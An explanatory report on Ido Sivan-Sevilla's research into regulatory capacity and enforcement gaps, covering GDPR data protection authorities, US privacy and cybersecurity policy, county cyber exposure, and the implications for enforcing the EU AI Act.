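# Ido Sivan-Sevilla on regulatory capacity, enforcement gaps and AI governance

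## Who Sivan-Sevilla is and how his cybersecurity research led to the argument

Ido Sivan-Sevilla is a scholar of technology policy who studies how governments carry out their privacy and cybersecurity rules. He argues that writing a digital law is easier than implementing it. The law's effect depends on the capacity of those who implement it, meaning their money, staff and technical expertise, and on whether anyone can hold them to account. Capacity is distinct from legal power, since an agency can have wide powers but almost no staff to use them. The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what its enforcers achieve.

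He came to the subject from the technical side, and his curriculum vitae lists eight years in technical cybersecurity posts (Sivan-Sevilla, 2023). In the Israeli Air Force, he led a team of eleven that secured the force's communications, and he spent a year running cybersecurity projects in the Israeli Prime Minister's Office. He has a computer science degree from the Technion in Haifa, a master's in public policy from the University of Minnesota and a doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He joined the University of Maryland in 2021 and in 2024 founded its Tech Policy Hub, which the university says aims to "study and expose gaps in privacy regimes across the world". Since 2026 he has been a senior lecturer at the Hebrew University, with a joint post in computer science and public policy, according to a later curriculum vitae (Sivan-Sevilla, 2026). He stated his argument in the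 title of a 2023 essay, *To Save Society from Digital Tech, Enable Scrutiny of How Policies Are Implemented*.

### Who enforces privacy law in Europe and the United States

Much of the argument concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It covers organisations established in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. These organisations need a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to process personal data. They must tell people what they do with the data, collect no more than they need and keep it secure. People can ask for a copy of their data and in some cases have it erased.

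Each member state has at least one data protection authority (DPA), an independent public agency that enforces these rules. Germany has a federal DPA and others in its states. A DPA can demand documents, audit a company and enter its premises. It can also issue a reprimand, order the company to change or stop what it does with data, and fine it. Fines for the more serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also requires each member state to give its DPA the people, money and technical resources it needs, but does not specify how much.

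Under the one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. If a user in France complains about a company with its European headquarters in Dublin, the French authority passes the case to the Irish one, which investigates and drafts a decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection to the draft. If the Irish authority rejects the objection, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. The rule lets a company deal with one regulator instead of twenty-seven, but it leaves a few authorities to handle the most demanding cases for the whole Union. Ireland's authority leads on many of the large American technology firms, and the authority in Luxembourg, which has a population under 700,000, leads on Amazon.

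The United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has legislated by sector, with separate laws for health records, financial data and children's data online, and different agencies enforce them. For much of the rest of the economy, the main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which relies on an old ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It typically charges a company with breaking its own privacy promises. It generally cannot fine a first offender under that ban, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. The FTC also polices ordinary consumer fraud and shares antitrust work with the Justice Department, so it has to divide its staff between privacy and other work. Some twenty states have passed general privacy laws of their own. California has a dedicated agency, while elsewhere enforcement mostly falls to the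 state attorney general, who has many other duties.

### Half a century of American policy on paper

Sivan-Sevilla's doctoral research examined how patchworks of this kind come about, a step before enforcement. *Explaining Policy Change in Governing Digital Technology Risks* (Sivan-Sevilla, 2019) brings together three papers, two on the United States and one on the EU. In all three, the thing to be explained is a "policy regime", the whole set of laws, rules and agencies that bear on one problem, whatever their origin.

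In his first paper on American policy, *Complementaries and Contradictions* (2019), Sivan-Sevilla studied how the federal government has balanced privacy against national security. He collected 63 policies on criminal investigation, foreign intelligence and cybersecurity from 1968 to 2018, including statutes, executive orders, agency rules and court rulings. He sorted them by whether they harmed privacy for the sake of security, struck a compromise, or served both. To explain the pattern, he used process tracing, a method of reconstructing a sequence of events from documents to test what caused the outcome.

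The two goals conflicted in 38 policies, and 21 of those, a slim majority, cut into privacy for the sake of security. The case for a long erosion of privacy rests less on this count than on the size of the new surveillance powers and his finding that a policy which encroaches on privacy is rarely reversed in full. Congress and business resisted wider surveillance in the 1980s and 1990s. Their resistance was much weaker after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress passed measures without meaningful debate.

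The paper bears on accountability because of how it defines harm. Sivan-Sevilla treats privacy as the control and knowledge people have over the use of their information, and reasons that the threat to privacy grows when policymakers relax oversight of those who collect that information. His privacy variable therefore largely measures how closely the collectors are overseen. The paper contains no figures on staff or budgets, so it provides no evidence about capacity.

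For the second American paper, *Framing and governing cyber risks* (2021), he read thirty federal cybersecurity policies from 1996 to 2018 and picked out 463 key sentences. He coded each by its part in handling a risk, from the first description of the problem to the steps required of companies. He wanted to know whether the way officials describe a cyber threat explains what they do about it.

Mostly it does not. The policies fell into three groups:

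| Sector | How the federal government governs cyber risk |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Private operators keep wide discretion over their own protection |
| Health and finance | Regulators with growing powers to monitor and enforce |
| The rest of the digital economy | Incentives and self-regulation |

The texts expressed alarm about the threat throughout, but this alarm was only loosely related to how much the government used coercion. The decision-making structure that officials had set up early on was a better predictor. Two decades of worsening attacks led to new measures in every sector, but nearly all of them followed the earlier pattern.

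This finding is useful for the later argument because it suggests that the strength of enforcement depends more on the institutions a sector inherits than on how serious its problem is. But it is based only on the text of policies, which can show that a health regulator was told to monitor hospitals but not whether it has the inspectors to do so. The two papers together led Sivan-Sevilla to conclude that governments were unlikely to write better checks on surveillance into policy themselves, and he wanted other actors to develop them. His later interest in civic technologies, tools that outsiders can use to check how rules work in practice, fits that conclusion.

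### Who controls cybersecurity certificates in the EU

Sivan-Sevilla developed the European paper into *Europeanisation on demand* (2020), which appeared in the 2021 volume of the *Journal of Public Policy*. It is about certification, in which an independent body tests a product, such as a smart meter or key card, against a security standard and vouches for the result. In 2019 the EU passed the Cybersecurity Act, which created a European framework for such certificates. Policymakers had promised to "fundamentally change" a fragmented system run by national governments. Sivan-Sevilla found that the new regime closely resembled the old one, and set out to explain why.

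Drawing on 41 documents and 18 interviews, he divided certification into writing standards, accrediting the bodies that apply them, and having those bodies evaluate products and issue certificates. In *Europeanization on Demand*, a summary for Cambridge University Press's blog, he reports that national authorities hold significant veto points in every component and can block the adoption of any European certificate. The older national routes also stay valid, so the framework adds to the existing arrangements instead of replacing them.

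He tested three explanations. The first was that a limited regime best solved the practical problems. This accounts for some features, but a fully European system would have dealt better with most of the problems policymakers had named, such as certificates that other countries did not recognise. The second was that the European Commission, the EU's executive, drove the outcome to gain influence. This explanation had some merit. The Commission tolerated the vetoes because the act gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a central place and might let European certificates displace national ones over time. The third was that the outcome reflected the interests of member states, above all France, Germany and the United Kingdom, then still a member. These three already had substantial certification capacities, and they used their influence to build control points into the new system.

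In this study, capacity gives countries bargaining power. Those that already had the laboratories and experts shaped the common rules to keep their position. However, Sivan-Sevilla did not measure those capacities, and the three countries were also the largest in the Union, so size alone might explain a good part of their influence. The study covers only the design of the law, before anyone had certified a product under it. Azrieli Foundation's *Uncovering the Complex Dynamics Shaping EU Cybersecurity Policy*, a magazine piece about the study, reports his view that the policies may backfire on consumers. Implementation of the framework has since stalled, and the Commission has proposed revising the act.

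### Governing by rules and governing by capacities

Sivan-Sevilla's later argument is easiest to state using a distinction from his 2023 article, *Supranational Security States for National Security Problems*, between governing by rules and governing by capacities. The article covers three decades of EU reform in export controls on dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses), network and information security, and border security. A government that works by rules tells others what they must do, for example by requiring export licences, while one that works by capacities has or assembles the means to act itself. An example of such a capacity is the EU border agency Frontex, which has its own uniformed corps.

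Sivan-Sevilla combines this distinction with another, between dealing with a threat directly and dealing with it through others. Together they give four logical types of what he calls a supranational security state, but he finds only three in practice. He holds that the fourth, which would confront threats directly through rules, cannot exist because direct contact with a hostile actor requires capacities. The type that emerged in each field depended on the path the field had already taken and on how the EU responded to crises.

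The article appeared in a special issue edited by Andreas Kruck and Moritz Weiss, and it uses a contrast from the issue's introduction, *The regulatory security state in Europe* (2023). The "positive state" relies on political authority and its own capacities, while the "regulatory state" relies on expertise and rules. Political scientists have long described the EU as mainly a regulatory state, and the GDPR fits that description well, because the EU wrote the rules and left national authorities to enforce them with national budgets. On this reading, the enforcement gap arises when a government makes rules but leaves others to provide the capacity to enforce them. Extending the contrast from security to privacy is an inference, though. The article's "capacities" include guards and equipment, so the term is broader than a regulator's money, staff and expertise, and the article does not cover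 whether any DPA has enough capacity.

### Measuring the exposed systems of American counties

None of these papers measured what implementers can do. A 2025 study of local government in the United States came closer, but it appeared two years after the essay, so it tests the argument in a new place more than it explains where the argument came from. The country's county governments, a little over 3,000 in all, run services such as courts, elections and public health, often with small technical teams. Harry, Sivan-Sevilla and McDermott (2025), in *Measuring the size and severity of the integrated cyber attack surface*, set out to measure how exposed these governments are through their attack surface, which is everything an outsider can reach and might try to break into.

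The team worked entirely from outside, using open-source intelligence, which is information that anyone can gather. They found 42,735 internet-facing devices belonging to 3,095 counties, 98% of the total, an average of about 14 per county. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Calculate Cyberattack Risk for All 50 States* reports that the scan also found 51,487 open ports, the numbered channels through which a device accepts connections.

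They assessed vulnerability in two ways. The service-based measure depends on which services a device offers to the internet, such as remote login, and how many kinds of attack have used such services in past incidents. The other measure uses Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software flaws, and is based on how severe each flaw is and how likely attackers are to exploit it. According to the University of Maryland, service-based risk grows with the size of a county's attack surface, and large counties offer attackers more ways in. CVE risk rises as population falls, because small counties are more likely to be running software with flaws that the vendor may have fixed long ago.

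Harry and colleagues found no correlation between the density of known flaws in a county's systems and the likelihood that attackers would exploit them, so counting flaws is a poor way to judge risk. CyberWire, in its notes to a podcast with the researchers, puts the share of vulnerabilities that lead to real-world exploitation at 3%. An administrator with few staff can fix those first and leave the rest for later, but identifying them takes expertise, which is itself part of capacity. In the same notes, CyberWire also warns of clusters of shared risk that can become a single point of failure for hundreds of otherwise independent counties.

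The result on small counties suggests but does not directly prove that thin capacity leaves systems unprotected. The team measured machines and used population as a stand-in for resources, but small counties also differ from large ones in other ways, such as the age of their equipment or their dependence on outside contractors. An external scan also misses any defences behind the exposed device. The University of Maryland's suggested remedies are consistent with the capacity explanation: counties should either shrink their digital footprint or hire more IT administrators to patch their systems. *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, is also consistent with it, calling state and local cybersecurity fragmented, underfunded and unprepared. A more direct test would be how quickly a county patches a flaw once it becomes public, and Sivan-Sevilla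 lists a 2025 workshop paper on that question.

Counties also differ from regulators, since they have to protect their own systems rather than make other organisations comply. Finding out whether money and expertise change how an enforcer behaves requires data on enforcers, and Sivan-Sevilla had turned to 18 European data protection authorities for that.

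## How money and expertise shape privacy enforcement in Europe

Sivan-Sevilla's study of European data protection authorities is the most direct test of his argument, because it compares regulators' resources and expertise with how they enforce the law. It came out online in 2022 and then in the *Journal of European Public Policy* as *Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR* (2024). The full tables are in an open conference version, *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*. The journal abstract reports the same sample of 18 authorities and the same main finding, that almost half have a strict strategy but many lack the resources and expertise to carry it out. The tables support this finding for a few authorities. They also suggest that authorities enforce more when their budgets depend on fines, an explanation to which he gives less weight.

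### Measuring what authorities intend and what they do

Sivan-Sevilla separates enforcement strategy from enforcement action because an overloaded agency may investigate little even if it wants to investigate a lot. To learn which choices an authority can make, he held 16 interviews with current and former DPA employees and outside experts. Only four of the interviewees worked at a DPA at the time. He derived eight yes/no items from the interviews, four on each of two scales.

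- **Breadth of monitoring:** whether the authority accepts complaints from anyone or only from the people affected, whether it has to deal with every complaint, whether it opens investigations on its own initiative, and whether it expands an investigation beyond the original complaint.
- **Level of coercion:** whether it fines without giving a second chance, whether it fines without a prior warning, whether it declined to go easy on companies when the GDPR was new, and whether it publishes the names of those it investigates.

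Each scale runs from 0 to 4, with one point for a yes and half a point for a "sometimes". Sivan-Sevilla approached 31 national authorities and 16 regional ones in Germany. Seventeen national authorities and Hamburg's regional authority gave complete answers, and ten of these 18 scored at least 2 on both scales.

The items are coarse measures. All the authorities except Hamburg's reported that they open investigations on their own initiative, so that item hardly distinguishes between them, and it does not measure how often they do so. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 representatives of data protection authorities in all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023, and some said a lack of resources kept them from opening such investigations at all.

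To measure how much the authorities act, Sivan-Sevilla used figures from 2019 and 2020 for 15 of them; Hungary, Iceland and the UK are missing. He calculated each authority's investigations as a share of complaints and its fines as a share of all its enforcement outputs, which also include warnings, reprimands, orders and bans. Nine of the 15 opened about one investigation or fewer for every three complaints, and fines made up less than half of the outputs of eleven. The first ratio is rough because it includes investigations that no complaint prompted, and Slovenia's is just over 100%.

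### Three hypotheses and a method for small samples

He tested three explanations for the differences:

- **Capacity.** Authorities with more money and technical experts should monitor more widely. The effect on coercion could go either way, since a stretched agency might avoid costly sanctions or use them to deter as many companies as possible.
- **Public attention.** Where newspapers write more about data protection, authorities should be more coercive.
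- **Budgets linked to fines.** An authority whose funding depends on the fines it collects should monitor and fine more.

Eighteen cases are too few for most statistical methods to separate several causes. Sivan-Sevilla therefore used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome. The method treats each condition as a set and gives each authority a membership score between 0 and 1. For technical expertise, he treated fewer than two experts as low and more than twelve as high, with six as the crossover point, where membership is 0.5. The software then checks which combinations are sufficient, meaning that authorities with the combination consistently show the outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome does not occur without it.

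Sivan-Sevilla acknowledges that the method describes patterns and does not establish causes or the size of an effect. The results also depend on where the researcher sets the thresholds.

### Capacity was sufficient for wide monitoring but not necessary

The privacy authorities in France, Poland and the UK had many technical experts, reported sufficient resources and chose wide monitoring. Those in Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia also chose wide monitoring, although they had few experts and reported insufficient resources. Capacity was therefore sufficient but not necessary for wide monitoring. Public attention was not associated with any strategy, and no combination of conditions explained how coercive an authority chose to be.

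The table gives the figures for these eight authorities and three others that matter below.

| Authority | Technical experts | Reported sufficient resources | Monitoring (0–4) | Coercion (0–4) | Investigations per 100 complaints | Fines as share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 25 | Yes | 4 | 2 | 50 | 16% |
| UK | 22 | Yes | 3 | 1 | No data | No data |
| Poland | 11 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 29 | 4% |
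| Belgium | 5 | No | 3 | 3 | 18 | 46% |
| Czech Republic | 4 | No | 3 | 0 | 3 | 83% |
| Netherlands | 4 | No | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 24% |
| Romania | 1 | No | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9% |
| Slovakia | 2 | No | 3 | 3 | 61 | 47% |
| Bulgaria | 7 | No | 1 | 1.5 | 74 | 77% |
| Hamburg | 7 | No | 2 | 1 | 80 | 51% |
| Estonia | 1 | Yes | 3 | 2 | 27 | 5% |

Twelve of the 18 authorities scored 3 or more on monitoring, but only three of the twelve had both experts and money. This is perhaps not surprising, since an agency can easily claim in a survey that it monitors widely. The resource question has a similar weakness. Eleven authorities reported sufficient resources, including Estonia and Iceland with one technical expert each, but these answers may reflect how much work the authorities expect to do as well as what resources they have.

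### The gap between strategy and action

Sivan-Sevilla claims that Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia could not put their strategies into practice because they lacked resources and expertise. To measure the gap between strategy and action, he put both on a 0-to-1 scale. He then added the difference between breadth of monitoring and the investigation rate to the difference between coercion and the fining rate. He counts a total of 1.0 or more as high divergence.

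The paper does not print the intermediate values, but they follow from its thresholds and the standard logistic formula for fsQCA. For Romania and the Czech Republic they are:

| Step | Romania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of monitoring | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Investigation rate | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Difference | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Level of coercion | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Fining rate | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Difference | 0.77 | 0.93 |
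| Total divergence | 1.54 | 1.71 |

Romania fits the claim well. Its authority described a broad and strict strategy but investigated few complaints and rarely issued fines. It also had the fewest staff per complaint of the 15 authorities, about one for every 200 complaints.

The Czech Republic has the larger total but fits the explanation badly. Its authority scored 0 on coercion because it gives second chances, warns companies first, was lenient when the GDPR was new and does not publish names. Yet fines made up 83% of its outputs, or 19 out of 23 going by the totals and averages in the paper. The formula takes absolute differences, so fining more than the strategy implies raises the total just as fining less would. Without that excess, the Czech total would be 0.78, below the cut-off. A shortage of staff can explain why the authority investigated so little, but it is a poor explanation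 for unexpectedly frequent fines. The fines may still be consistent with the strategy, because an authority that settles most cases informally may take formal action only against the companies that ignore it, and then most of its few formal outputs will be fines.

Slovakia does not belong in the group either. Sivan-Sevilla's text lists it among the authorities that could not follow their strategy, but the corresponding row of his results table omits it. The table is correct, because Slovakia's divergence is only about 0.4. Estonia's divergence of 1.12 passes the cut-off, but its authority reported sufficient resources. That leaves Belgium, the Netherlands and Romania as clear cases of poorly resourced authorities that did less than they intended. Even these differ only modestly from better-resourced authorities, since Belgium scores 1.11 and France 0.88.

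Sivan-Sevilla found a correlation of only 0.168 between staff per complaint and the investigation rate. He argues that the investigation rate is therefore not merely a product of workload, which makes it a fairer measure of an authority's choices. The weak correlation is also evidence against a simple capacity explanation, because if capacity drove enforcement across the whole sample, one would expect authorities with more staff per complaint to investigate noticeably more.

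### Bulgaria and budgets that depend on fines

Bulgaria's authority investigated and fined far more than its strategy suggested. The strategy scored 1 on monitoring and 1.5 on coercion, yet investigations came to 74% of complaints and fines made up 77% of the authority's outputs. Sivan-Sevilla calls that fining rate the highest in the sample, but the Czech rate was higher. He suggests the Bulgarian authority fines so much because its budget depends on fines, but says the mechanism is unclear and needs a case study.

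His 2023 essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives a very different impression. He writes that Bulgarian authorities "monitor passively and are hesitant to act", and describes France as proactive and strict. This roughly matches the two countries' strategies but not what Bulgaria did. "Passively" is doubtful even for Bulgaria's strategy, because the country earned its one monitoring point for opening investigations on its own initiative. France was strict in the size of its fines, which averaged €10.5 million, but fines made up only 16% of its outputs.

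The data support the explanation based on fine-linked budgets better than the paper suggests. The three authorities whose budgets were linked to fines, those of Bulgaria, Hamburg and Slovakia, are also the only three that Sivan-Sevilla places high on both investigating and fining. All three reported insufficient resources. Later figures from noyb, a privacy group that brings complaints and lawsuits under the GDPR, fit this pattern. In noyb's analysis of official statistics for 2018 to 2023, *Data Protection Day* (2025), Slovakia had the highest share of cases ending in a fine, at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%.

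Three cases cannot prove that the link causes the fines, and the study records only whether a link exists, not how much money depends on it. Funding a regulator this way would also be risky. *Trends in Privacy Enforcement* (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2021), Sivan-Sevilla's summary of the research, treats the link as a possible threat to an authority's independence. An agency that needs the revenue may also pursue many easy cases rather than a few important ones. Slovakia issued 542 fines in 2025, more than any other country, but they averaged under €900.

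### Ireland, Luxembourg and forum shopping

Forum shopping means that a company sets up where it expects the most lenient regulator, which then leads its cross-border cases under the one-stop-shop. Sivan-Sevilla argues in the summary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation that understaffed authorities might make forum shopping worse, and that this raises doubts about the EU's readiness for AI. In the 2023 essay he goes further and writes that companies "eagerly exploit" the differences between regulators.

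The study only indirectly supports the idea that companies shop around for a regulator. It shows that authorities differ, and companies would have no reason to shop around if they didn't. But it has no data on where companies locate or why, and neither Ireland nor Luxembourg, which host large technology firms, is among the 18. Ireland's regulator also does not appear short of resources. According to Euronews (2025), it grew from 213 staff in early 2024 to 251, handled about 11,000 new cases and imposed €652 million in fines. PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025* cites a comparison that uses a lower count of 175 Irish staff. Even that is about one for every 31,000 inhabitants, against one per 280,000 in France. But population is a poor measure of how many staff the Irish authority needs, because it supervises companies on behalf of the whole Union.

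The better evidence of problems in cross-border cases is about regulators' willingness to enforce the law and the procedures they follow. noyb points out that its two biggest cases against Meta had to go to the European Data Protection Board before the Irish authority fined the company almost €1.6 billion in total. The Irish authority then challenged parts of three of the board's binding decisions in court, disputing the extent of the board's powers. *Decentralized but Coordinated*, an academic study of the Meta and Clearview AI cases, finds persistent shortcomings that the board's recent initiatives have not fully fixed.

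### Enforcement and resources since the study

The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts total GDPR fines at €7.1 billion from May 2018 to January 2026. The country figures in *Clarity in action* (2026), the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), add up to €1.16 billion for 2025. Ireland, with four fines, and France, with 84, account for 88% of that sum.

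Only 1.3% of cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to noyb. France had the most technical experts in Sivan-Sevilla's sample but one of the lowest rates, at 0.10%. The size of its fines suggests that expertise does more to help an authority win difficult cases against large companies than to increase the number of fines. A low rate does not prove that enforcement is weak, since many complaints are trivial and an authority can close others with an order or a reprimand.

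The Dutch case is harder to reconcile with the capacity argument. The Dutch authority is one of the three clear cases of a regulator that did less than it intended and reported too few resources. According to noyb, its budget then rose by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines. The totals in Sivan-Sevilla's data imply four fines in 2019, and the EDPB lists four for 2025. noyb concludes that authorities lack the political will to confront large companies. noyb has an interest in that conclusion, and fines are only part of a regulator's work, but the Dutch figures show that a larger budget alone does not guarantee more fines.

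FRA's interviews suggest another reason why extra money may not lead to more fines. Most interviewees said they have to respond to every complaint, and many authorities put complaints ahead of other tasks, so new staff can end up spending their time handling them. Several interviewees also reported difficulty hiring people with the right technical and legal skills, because private employers compete for them and some countries recruit through general civil service exams that mostly attract generalists. On this account, authorities often lack specialists and the freedom to assign them to cases they choose, rather than money as such.

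Recent national figures show both growth and cuts:

- **Austria** reported sufficient resources in Sivan-Sevilla's survey. Its authority now expects its budget to fall from €6.1 million in 2025 to €5.9 million in 2026, according to the law firm E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025*. In noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*, the group argues that this violates the GDPR's funding requirement. It adds that the authority had relied on about 20 administrative interns who must leave after a year, taking what they have learned with them.
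- **The Czech Republic** received more than 2,500 complaints in 2025, a record, and its authority asked for more staff, as MLex's *Czech data regulator lacks staff to deal with growing pressure, report says* (2026) recounts. It issued five fines that year.
- **Romania** still has only one staff member per 657,000 inhabitants, according to the comparison in PPC Land, but it issued 102 fines in 2025. They averaged about €4,300.

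The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) shares expertise to help authorities that lack it. It pays outside experts to write technical reports and build tools such as software for auditing websites, and in October 2025 it trained 50 participants from 24 countries in auditing AI. This helps small authorities that cannot hire a specialist, though they still need someone to run the investigation. The head of the board's secretariat says in the EDPB report that the board's own staffing no longer matches its needs, despite an increase for 2026.

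### New deadlines for cross-border cases

The EU has responded to the delays with a new procedural law, Regulation 2025/2518. Under the regulation, as described by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), an authority that receives a cross-border complaint will have six weeks to pass it to the presumed lead authority. The lead authority will then have 12 months from confirming its role to submit a draft decision in a simple case, or 15 months in a more complex one. In exceptional circumstances, it can extend the 15-month deadline once by up to 12 months. It must also send the other authorities a summary of the key issues within three months, so that they can raise disagreements before the investigation is finished.

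The EDPB counts 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final one-stop-shop decisions in 2025. It did not have to settle any of that year's disputes with a binding decision, which it sees as a sign of growing consensus. It could also mean that authorities were less willing to contest another authority's draft decision, and the figures fit either explanation.

If an authority misses a deadline, its late step or decision remains valid, according to Arthur Cox, but a court can consider the delay when judging whether the authority handled a complaint properly. The campaign network EDRi fears in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the final text may entrench old problems and create new ones. The law does not cover purely domestic cases, according to the law firm Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, so it will not help with most of the Romanian or Czech backlog if those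 complaints are local.

The regulation sets deadlines for authorities but leaves national governments to pay for the staff. A short-staffed lead authority might meet the deadlines by taking people off its own investigations, which many authorities already give up first. It will take some time to see whether this happens. The rules apply to complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, so the first 15-month deadlines cannot fall before July 2028.

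## From privacy to AI: what the argument predicts for the EU AI Act and the United States

Sivan-Sevilla has written little about AI, and mostly in work on other subjects. He prepared the DPA study for a journal's special issue on AI governance, but it appeared in a regular issue. In the conference version, *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, he reasons that data protection is central to how the EU governs AI because many AI systems use personal data to predict and classify people's behaviour. Twelve DPAs had by then published guidance or strategy documents on AI. He concludes that understaffed and underfunded authorities let companies escape strict enforcement, and he therefore doubts whether the EU is ready for AI. His 2021 summary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation ends with the same doubt.

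Sivan-Sevilla's 2023 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* opens by describing the rush to make AI policy. In 2022 alone, he writes, the United States passed nine federal and 21 state laws related to AI, and writers in *Nature*, *The Economist* and elsewhere called for new agencies for emerging technology. He objects that these proposals overlook implementation. His examples of harm from AI mostly involve public bodies, such as police forces whose machine learning software led to wrongful arrests and algorithms that wrongly denied people unemployment benefits. None involves the large general-purpose models that later laws were written to control.

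He does not appear to have published anything since then on the EU AI Act or on how to regulate the most advanced models. His CPDP conference profile, *Ido Sivan-Sevilla (Remote Speaker)*, lists machine learning among the fields whose governance he studies. The *Privacy Research Day* programme from CNIL, the French data protection authority, lists a 2026 talk on adaptive regulation by him and three colleagues, but the listing does not mention AI. Any prediction about AI law is therefore an inference from his work on privacy.

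### From overstretched privacy regulators to AI

The inference has four steps:

1. AI systems often use personal data, so DPAs already regulate them.
2. A new AI law gives regulators more to do.
3. Agencies that lack staff and expertise cannot turn new powers into action.
4. Companies exploit the differences between strong and weak regulators.

There is good evidence that DPAs already regulate AI. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026), a monthly review of cases worldwide, lists the dominance of privacy, data protection and cybersecurity as its first pattern. Sivan-Sevilla gives the example of Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from photographs of people who had not consented. Regulators in France, Greece, Austria and the UK found that it had broken privacy law. IAPP's *A February in the lives of European privacy regulators* (2026) reports that the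 Dutch authority has made AI one of its three priorities for the next two years. In Sivan-Sevilla's study, the Dutch authority was one of the poorly resourced authorities that did less than they intended.

In *How experienced are Data Protection Authorities in enforcement concerning AI?*, Joanna Mazur, Claudio Novelli and Zuzanna Choińska ask how much DPAs have learned from such work and draw lessons for the AI Act. A European conference of privacy scholars chose the paper as one of the three most likely to make policymakers think or act, according to CPDP's *PLSC Europe 2025 Top Policy Provocations* (2026).

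How much a new law adds to a DPA's workload depends on whom the government appoints to enforce it. The AI Act mostly leaves that choice open, but for high-risk AI in policing, migration control and the courts, governments must appoint either a DPA or another body that meets the same standard of independence. These uses are close to the ones that worry Sivan-Sevilla in the essay. Under this rule, some DPAs will probably have to supervise the police's use of AI as well as handle complaints.

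The claim about shortages has weaker support, since only three authorities in the DPA study clearly fit it and extra money did not lead to more fines in the Netherlands. The privacy evidence therefore supports predicting only that an AI regulator without specialists will struggle to use its powers, and that even one with specialists may choose not to use them.

### Who enforces the AI Act, and from when

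The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets stricter rules for riskier uses. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT, have separate duties.

Enforcement is split between national and European bodies. Each member state appoints at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify some of these systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) also describes a board of national representatives and a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to models with systemic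 risk.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems.

| Rules | When they apply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Since February 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2025 | National authorities |
| General-purpose models | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI and marking AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026; existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark content | Mostly national authorities |
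| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | From 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
| High-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |

The EU AI Act's penalties are large. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office can also demand documents, access a model to evaluate it and order the provider to reduce its risks.

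Many governments missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for designating authorities to use the national powers. The bans became enforceable the same day. Króliński (2026), in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, reports that by early 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their AI authorities, and another ten were in the process of doing so. For about half a year, most member states therefore had no officially designated agency to enforce the bans. This gap arises at an earlier stage than the one Sivan-Sevilla measured, because the DPAs he studied already existed and had their powers.

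The delay to the high-risk rules is more ambiguous evidence. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reads the 16-month postponement for high-risk uses as a sign of a gap between regulatory ambition and capacity. The Commission cited the late appointment of national authorities when it proposed the delay in November 2025, but it also cited missing technical standards, and many companies had lobbied for more time. Postponement narrows the enforcement gap only by reducing what the law currently requires, and although it gives governments time to hire staff, it does not oblige them to do so.

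The need for those people will be considerable because most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. An authority will often be the first outsider to examine a system, and it will do so only after the company has started selling it. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. He warns that if regulators depend on companies for knowledge, companies can shape how regulators understand the risks.

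The AI Act does more than the GDPR to reveal when authorities lack money or staff. Both laws require governments to fund their authorities adequately, but the AI Act also requires governments to report to the Commission on these resources every two years. The first reports were due in August 2025, when most countries had yet to appoint an authority. The next are due in August 2027, four months before the rules for high-risk uses apply. If those reports include numbers of technical staff, researchers could repeat part of Sivan-Sevilla's comparison before the main test of enforcement begins.

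### Poland's single regulator and the dispersed alternative

Governments must also decide whether to concentrate their experts or spread them out. Króliński finds that most of the 19 countries that had designated or proposed authorities by early 2026 spread the work among existing regulators. France plans to involve 14 bodies. Poland and Lithuania each chose a single market surveillance authority, and only Poland is building a new institution for the purpose, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI).

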